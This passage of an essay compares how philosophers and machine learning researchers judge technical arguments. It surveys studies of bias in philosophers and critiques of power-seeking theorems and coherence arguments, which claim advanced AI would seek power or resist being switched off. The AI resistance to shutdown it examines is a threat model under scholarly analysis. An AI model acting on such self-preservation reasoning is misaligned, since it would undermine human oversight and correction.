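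In an informal trial, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round alongside proposals by human researchers. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last, so fluent writing evidently didn't make up for the weaker proposal's flaws.

### The missing experiment

All of this evidence is indirect. Nobody appears to have shown machine learning researchers and laypeople the same alignment argument with and without irrelevant technical detail.

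Much of the material for such an experiment already exists. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues collected critiques of positions in AI safety, philosophy and other subjects for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025). Experts scored each critique for strength, correctness and clarity, and separately for "dead weight", the amount of text unrelated to criticizing the position. By August 2026 the collection had grown to 1,461 arguments, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of them, but agreement was fairly high where others rated the same arguments.

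These experts looked for dead weight because the scoring rules required it, so their ratings don't show whether dead weight sways ordinary readers. An experimenter could test this by adding an irrelevant technical sentence to a critique that has a known strength and no dead weight, then showing both versions to people who have never seen the rules.

Researchers can do the same with short explanations like those in the neuroscience studies. The table gives an invented example for the question of why an AI system trained on people's ratings of its answers might mislead people.

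| | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | Raters can only penalize the mistakes they notice, so training also favours answers that hide mistakes. | Training with ratings doesn't always produce accurate systems, and inaccurate systems can mislead people. |
| **With technical sentence** | The same, followed by: "Backpropagation calculates how to adjust each of the network's weights." | The same, followed by the same sentence. |

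The sentence about backpropagation is true, but it explains nothing because it applies equally to systems that mislead people and systems that don't. It comes at the end to avoid the wording problem in the 2008 materials.

Two more versions would help to interpret the results. One would add an irrelevant, nontechnical sentence of the same length, to show whether readers react to the technical detail or just to the extra words. The other would add a relevant result, such as an experiment in which raters approved more wrong answers after training than before. The 2022 pilot couldn't settle whether machine learning researchers want evidence or like familiar form, but this version could. If they want evidence, the relevant result should raise their ratings and the sentence about backpropagation should not. If they like familiar form, both should raise them.

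The experiment should also include arguments that AI systems will be safe, some of them equally circular ("AI systems are tools, so they won't have goals of their own"). Otherwise, researchers who dismiss the risk might rate every argument low and seem resistant to padding when they are only rejecting the conclusion. Readers should rate both how likely the conclusion is and how satisfying they find the explanation, because irrelevant neuroscience affected satisfaction more than verdicts.

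Recruiting would be the hard part. If each person rates one text, the comparison could need about 1,000 researchers, as with neuroscientists. At Field's response rate of 10%, that would take about 10,000 invitations. Asking each researcher to rate a dozen short texts would reduce the number of researchers needed, but it would also give them more chances to guess what the experiment is about.

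## Philosophers judging technical arguments

Most philosophers who read alignment arguments know less than machine learning researchers about how neural networks learn, but they have spent years analyzing arguments. How much this practice protects them from appealing but empty arguments depends on which skills it improves.

### What studying philosophy improves

The largest study of the question is *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025), in which Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez analysed test scores and survey answers from more than 600,000 American college students. Philosophy majors scored higher than students of any other subject on the Law School Admission Test and on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination. They also reported better intellectual habits, such as open-mindedness. They already had some of these advantages when they started college,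 but they stayed ahead after Prinzing and Vazquez adjusted for that. However, students choose their own majors, so those who pick philosophy may be people who would have improved in any subject.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, cite smaller studies that suggest the same. Philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers. Philosophy graduate students were also much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. But a 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a well-known puzzle about testing an "if-then" rule.

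Results like these suggest a better ability to tell good explanations from bad ones more than a better ability to resist irrelevant details. Among Fernandez-Duque's psychology students, too, the better reasoners were often better at spotting circular explanations but generally no more resistant to irrelevant brain facts. If philosophers have the same kind of advantage, they should be good at noticing a gap in an argument but no better than other people at ignoring a technical term that seems to fill it.

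### The expertise defence

Most research on philosophers' judgement concerns their verdicts on imaginary cases rather than their assessment of technical arguments. Philosophers often test a theory by describing a case and asking what seems true of it. In the early 2000s, experimental philosophers began asking laypeople about such cases and found that their answers changed with things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the cases. Proponents of the "expertise defence" reply that these studies asked the wrong people. They argue that trained philosophers' verdicts on cases should be more reliable than laypeople's, just as we don't judge physics by laypeople's hunches about falling objects.

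Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, considered whether philosophers might have better concepts, better theories or more practical skill with hypothetical cases, and found no good reason to believe that any of these makes their verdicts more reliable. Critics of the defence also appeal to research on how expertise develops. Chess players and weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, outperform novices, while clinical psychiatrists and long-range political forecasters, who mostly don't find out, generally do no better than novices. Philosophers resemble the second group because they never find out when they have misjudged an imaginary case.

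Bach (2019), in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, gives three reasons to reject the comparison between philosophers and other experts. The tasks other experts fail at differ from the relevant tasks in philosophy. Researchers often judged those experts against simple statistical formulas, a standard that makes little sense for philosophy. The critics also leave out findings about expertise that are more favourable to philosophers. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues that philosophers do get enough feedback.

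Bach's reply weakens an argument from analogy, but it doesn't show that philosophers judge cases well. The point about feedback also applies to some skills more than others. A philosopher whose argument has a gap will probably hear about it from a referee or a hostile questioner, sometimes within minutes. So even if the critics are right about verdicts on cases, by their own theory philosophers should become good at finding gaps in arguments.

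Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes two standards for how good philosophers would have to be for the defence to work. On the "master" model, experts' verdicts are far better than lay verdicts in general, as in chess, where an average club player beats an international master in about 0.6% of games. There is no comparable gap in philosophy. One experiment asked whom the name "Gödel" would refer to if Kurt Gödel had stolen his famous theorem from an unknown man called Schmidt. About 84% of philosophers of language gave the answer standard in their field, and so did 77% of laypeople. These similar results could mean that laypeople judge the case well too, but they rule out a large expert advantage.

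The "immunity" model requires only that irrelevant factors sway experts less. This requirement is close to what "resistance" means in this subject, and it is easier to test.

### Trolleys, diseases and sharks

In the "trolley problem", a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar and reject pushing the person, but those who read the pushing case first judge the diversion more harshly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers about as much as comparison groups.

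Their 2015 study compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, with 921 academics from other fields. Participants gave the diversion and pushing cases the same rating 24% of the time when they read the diversion case first, and 45% of the time when they read the pushing case first. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the others. Among ethics professors, whose pairs included a variant with a trapdoor instead of a push, the figure rose from 26% to 56%.

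Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used a problem about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Half of the participants read the same options described in terms of deaths. A similar problem about a nuclear accident gave similar results, and the table combines the two.

| Share choosing the gamble | Philosophers | Other academics |
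|---|---|---|
| Options described as deaths | 79% | 83% |
| Options described as lives saved | 32% | 43% |
| Difference due to wording | 47 points | 40 points |

Wording multiplied the odds of choosing the gamble by 7.9 among philosophers and 6.4 among the others. Allowing for sampling error, the philosophers' figure could be anywhere from about a quarter smaller than the others' to about twice as large. The study was therefore large enough to show that philosophers are not immune to the effect of wording, though they may be slightly less susceptible than the others.

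Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the other participants over the first trolley case (a median of 98 seconds against 49), but order and wording affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who already knew about these effects, or called themselves experts on them, were no less affected.

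Some of these answers may have been reasonable. Readers could take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. Treating the numbers as minimums would favour the safe option when the wording is about lives saved and the gamble when it is about deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem people read, but answers to that problem shifted towards those given under the opposite wording.

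Rini (2015), in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, objects to testing philosophers with famous cases. Philosophers, unlike laypeople, have seen these cases before, so the two groups aren't doing the same task. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for twenty years may be recalling and defending an old view instead of judging afresh.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, partly avoided this by testing five biases with moral scenarios, some of them unfamiliar. In one, Carl can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make the noise, which the question described as resulting in either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. This change of wording swayed laypeople but had no significant effect on expert moral philosophers. Across all five scenarios, the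 biases affected both groups. The effect was smaller for experts, but the difference was not significant.

The experts' advantage is therefore either real in some cases or a product of chance. When Schwitzgebel asked in the comments on Horvath and Wiegmann's article how secure it was, Wiegmann answered that the advantage in the shark case would not survive a correction for testing five biases, but the advantage in a version of the disease problem would. The disease result is odd because that problem is the best known of the five yet produced the largest effect, and because the 2015 study found no expert advantage on it. Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody could have predicted by reflection alone where philosophers would do better.

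Later research has cast doubt on two findings that reflected badly on philosophers. According to Horvath, a larger experiment found no sign that philosophers judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves, and attempts to replicate studies in which a smell of disinfectant changed moral judgements have generally failed.

Training may also change verdicts without improving judgement. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* describes a study by Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel that followed philosophy undergraduates in Warsaw for three and a half years. The students' verdicts changed on some well-known cases, mostly ones they had discussed in class, but the change did not carry over to other cases. The researchers suspect the students had simply learned the textbook answers.

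### Words with two senses

One test more closely matches the difficulties of alignment arguments, which use everyday words such as "goal" and "power" in special senses. In *Philosophers' linguistic expertise*, Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot (2022) studied what happens when a word's usual sense interferes with the intended one. "See" usually means seeing with the eyes, and people normally see what is in front of them. In "Jack sees the problems that lie behind him", "sees" means only that Jack knows what problems he had. A reader who can't set aside the usual sense will find the sentence strange.

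Philosophical arguments can go wrong by shifting between two senses of a word. Macbeth "sees" a dagger that isn't there. Someone who then takes "sees" in its ordinary sense, which implies that the thing seen exists, may conclude that there must be a non-physical dagger in front of Macbeth.

Fischer and colleagues asked 92 psychology undergraduates, 72 philosophers and 22 specialists in the philosophy of perception to rate how plausible such sentences were. The sentences used either "sees" or "is aware of", which should mean the same here but is less tied to eyesight. All three groups rated the "sees" versions lower, by 0.40 standard deviations for the undergraduates, 0.69 for the philosophers and 0.78 for the specialists.

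Philosophers rated the "sees" sentences about the same as the undergraduates did, so the larger difference doesn't mean they were worse. It came from their higher ratings for "is aware of". They were clearly better at making sense of sentences such as "Chuck is aware of the spot on the wall behind him", which takes some skill at setting aside an irrelevant association. That skill didn't help with "sees", where the association is strongest.

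The result could also reflect a dislike of the phrasing. A philosopher might understand that Jack knows about his past problems and still find "sees the problems that lie behind him" awkward. Plausibility ratings can't distinguish this from a misunderstanding.

### How far these biases resemble explanatory allure

None of these experiments measured explanatory allure. Participants gave a verdict on a case or rated a sentence, but did not judge the quality of explanations. The irrelevant factor was order or wording, whereas allure comes from material added to an explanation. Most of the cases also have no agreed answer, while a circular explanation is circular however it is phrased. A philosopher whose verdicts on trolley cases shift with order or wording might therefore still reliably recognize a circular explanation.

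That difference may explain why reflection didn't help. Asking Brashier's students to judge whether a statement was true protected them from the effect of repetition, but only when they knew the answer. A philosopher who stops to think about the boxcar has no such fact to recall, although there is often an answer to find when checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

The finding most relevant to explanations concerns the "doctrine of double effect", which holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing is worse than diverting. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed it if they read the diversion case first, but only 46% did if they read the pushing case first. When two pairs of cases were both ordered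 to favour such distinctions, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were ordered the other way. Among people with doctorates who worked on ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

It seems the order shaped the philosophers' verdicts, and they then adopted the principle that best explained them. If so, philosophical skill can help someone construct an appealing explanation for a judgement that has another cause. But the 2015 study did not reproduce the effect, with 59% endorsing the doctrine in one order and 62% in the other. Too few participants matched the original conditions for a proper comparison, so the question remains open.

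The only philosophers who appear to have been tested on padded explanations were among the 580 graduates in the 2019 study of reductive explanations. The remaining evidence is how philosophers have handled real technical arguments about AI. Two of these arguments rest on mathematics, and philosophers have criticised both in detail.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Carlsmith's argument assumes that power is useful for almost any objective. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this idea mathematically. They considered an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward. An "optimal policy" is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward in the long run.

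In a small example of the main idea, an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, A, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose between three others, B, C and D. The agent stays forever in the end state it reaches, so only the reward there matters. Suppose the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign them. A gets the 4 in six of these, because the other three rewards can then be arranged in six ways. In the other 18, the best end state is on the right. Going right is therefore optimal for 18 of the 24 orderings, or three in four. With *k* end states on the right and one on the left, the share is:

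share of orderings that favour the right = *k* / (*k* + 1)

With 99 end states on the right, 99% of orderings favour going right. If A is the state of being switched off and the others are things the agent could do while running, most orderings favour staying on.

The paper defines the power of a position, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average over many possible rewards. Going left gives the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is 2.5. Going right gives the best of three rewards, which is 4 in three-quarters of the orderings and 3 in the rest, for an average of 3.75. In this sense going right offers more power, and most orderings favour it. The theorems extend the reasoning to much larger environments, provided the options on one side include a copy of those on the other.

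### From orderings to trained systems

The arithmetic is correct, and it is interesting that an agent can favour keeping its options open without anyone having given it a desire for power. But a reader may conclude that an AI system trained by a company will probably resist being switched off, which doesn't follow without several further premises.

The biggest problem concerns the word "most". Three in four is a share of orderings, and it is a probability only if each ordering is equally likely. Developers don't choose rewards at random. If they reliably give the highest reward for shutting down when asked, going left is optimal and the other 18 orderings are irrelevant. Someone could reply that developers can't control what goals a system ends up with, so those goals might as well be random. That may be true, but it is a claim about training that the theorem doesn't establish.

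Philosophers have long been familiar with this kind of step. Under the "principle of indifference", people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them. A long-known problem is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose the agent can also choose which of three rooms it is switched off in, and the rewards can differ by room. The left path now also leads to three end states, and the share that favours staying on drops from 75% to 50%, although the agent's character hasn't changed.

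The theorems also describe optimal policies, which training may not produce. A network learns from the situations it encounters and may never find the action that would earn the most reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) partly fixes this by replacing optimality with a weaker condition, that changing some setting can redirect the system towards different outcomes. But the proof still relies on counting settings, so it doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce.

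The remaining difficulty is the word "power", which in the paper means having good options on average. In ordinary use it suggests power over other people, and a reader can confuse the two meanings. An agent that goes right has kept its options open without taking anything from anyone.

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate of the risk among Carlsmith's twelve reviewers. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), he raises five challenges to the leading theorems and concludes that they do not establish what people have used them to support. An important part of his case is that an agent could find some power useful without pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad already thought the risk was tiny, so he had a strong motive to look for gaps in the argument, but his motive doesn't affect how large those gaps are.

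Turner came to share some of the doubts. The proof in the 2021 paper is correct, but he later wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper so that it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are of practical use for predicting what training produces. The best-known warning about applying the theorem to trained systems therefore came from a machine learning researcher.

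Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, did some of the mathematics himself, rebuilding the formal argument to see which parts held up. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he used decision theory to study what agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that they tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. He found no such tendency towards some other supposedly universal aims, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results support predictions of catastrophe only weakly.

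### Money pumps and coherence

According to the second argument, any sufficiently advanced agent will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Such an agent assigns a number to each outcome, weights the numbers by their probabilities and picks the action with the highest total. If advanced AI is like this, its makers have reason to worry, because an agent that maximises a fixed quantity will usually get less of it if people switch the agent off or change its goals.

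"Money pump" arguments support the claim. Suppose someone who owns an apple prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. They pay a cent to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana and a third to swap the banana for an apple. They now have what they started with, minus three cents, and a trader can repeat the cycle until their money runs out.

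Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argued in *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2017) that agents throw away things they value if they don't act like utility maximisers, so a capable agent should become more like one. Writers on AI often added that "coherence theorems" prove this.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked up the theorems. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), he argued that none of those usually cited states that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk ending up with something worse than it could have had. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences can be represented by expected utility if they meet certain conditions. It doesn't cover what happens to an agent whose preferences don't meet them.

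One of these conditions is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley's objection is mainly about agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday plus $100 to the holiday alone, but has no preference between a piano and either of them. The agent can't be indifferent between the piano and the holiday, because then it would prefer the holiday plus $100 to the piano.

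Such an agent seems vulnerable to a money pump. It starts with the holiday plus $100, swaps that for the piano, and then swaps the piano for the plain holiday. It doesn't mind either swap, but it ends up $100 poorer. Thornley describes a simple rule that prevents this: never choose an option that is worse than one you turned down earlier. After giving up the holiday plus $100, the agent refuses the plain holiday and keeps the piano. The rule never makes it act against its preferences, because it didn't prefer the plain holiday to the piano.

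Most of the replies made new arguments. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), described an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that acts only when every member agrees. The members could often all expect to do better by making a deal in advance, such as letting a random draw decide whose wishes prevail. A committee that made enough of these deals would end up acting like a single maximiser. On this view, incomplete preferences may not last even if they are safe from money pumps.

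Another worry is that the rule might eventually make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete, because an agent that remembers everything it has turned down has fewer and fewer acceptable choices. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that agents following a rule of this type can avoid ending up with something worse than they could have had, and argues that their preferences need not become complete in practice.

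Thornley's title is too strong, since a money-pump argument becomes a theorem once somebody writes down enough assumptions. The main point still holds, because those assumptions have to be defended as descriptions of advanced AI, and calling the result a theorem doesn't do that.

Rohin Shah, a machine learning researcher who later co-authored the 2021 power-seeking paper, raised an older objection in 2018. He argued that *any* behaviour maximises some utility function, if the function may depend on the agent's whole history. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives the top score to exactly those twitches. So even if advanced AI must act like a utility maximiser, this alone doesn't show that it will pursue goals in the world or resist being switched off.

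### What the philosophers contributed

In both disputes, the philosophers mainly contributed by comparing a theorem's statement with the conclusion people drew from it and identifying what was missing. This requires reading the theorem's conditions one by one and noticing when a change of wording changes the meaning, as when "most orderings" becomes "probably" or "has no preference" becomes "is indifferent", but it requires no special knowledge of neural networks. The philosophy graduates who do so well on tests of logical reasoning are practised at the same sort of thing.

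Judging a technical argument also requires some ability to resist being impressed by it. In Eriksson's experiment, adding an irrelevant equation to an abstract raised the ratings it received from humanities and social science graduates. A real theorem on the right topic should be far more impressive. Thorstad and Thornley were not deterred. Other philosophers may have been, but the literature wouldn't show it because they would have had no reason to write a paper about it.

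For other parts of the work, philosophers depended on other people or had to become a different kind of expert. Anyone can check 24 orderings, but the general power-seeking theorems have long proofs. Thorstad's case is mainly about what follows from the theorems, so a philosopher who had to rely on referees for the proofs could still make that case. But if a proof had contained an error, that philosopher would probably have missed it while arguing about the interpretation.

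A philosopher can also notice that a premise is missing without knowing whether it is true. Logic can't settle whether training gives systems goals that are close to random or close to what their makers intended, or whether it would wear away incomplete preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell's committee suggests. Thornley went on to work with people who could train systems. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), he and four colleagues trained simple simulated agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, as one would expect of an agent with no preference about when it is switched off. This is evidence that training can produce such a pattern in a small, artificial world, but further experiments are needed to find out whether it can do so in a large language model.

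Ballantyne's limit on outsiders applies to a philosopher who finds the gap and then concludes that AI systems won't seek power. That conclusion requires evidence about AI systems.

Shah and Turner, who had technical backgrounds, also found the gaps, and their objections were as basic as any philosopher's. Philosophical training may make a person more likely to notice a missing premise, or anyone who studies one of these arguments for months may notice it. Neither dispute can show which is true, because nobody gave the same argument to both groups and counted how many people in each noticed the missing premise.

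These cases can't show how often philosophers notice flaws in technical arguments, because the cases are well known as a result of a critic's success. A philosopher who read about coherence theorems in 2018, found the idea persuasive and moved on would have left no record. Versions of that argument had circulated for about fifteen years when Thornley's objection appeared. If 200 philosophers had read it by then and one objected in print, the share who noticed the problem could have been 0.5% or much higher, depending on how many noticed it and said nothing.

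To measure the rate, researchers would need a set of technical arguments chosen in advance, some complete and some with an essential premise removed. The complete ones matter as much as the others because philosophers learn to look for missing premises, and a determined reader can find one in almost any argument about the real world. Someone who objected to everything would catch every faulty argument and appear well protected unless the researchers also counted how many sound ones that person rejected.
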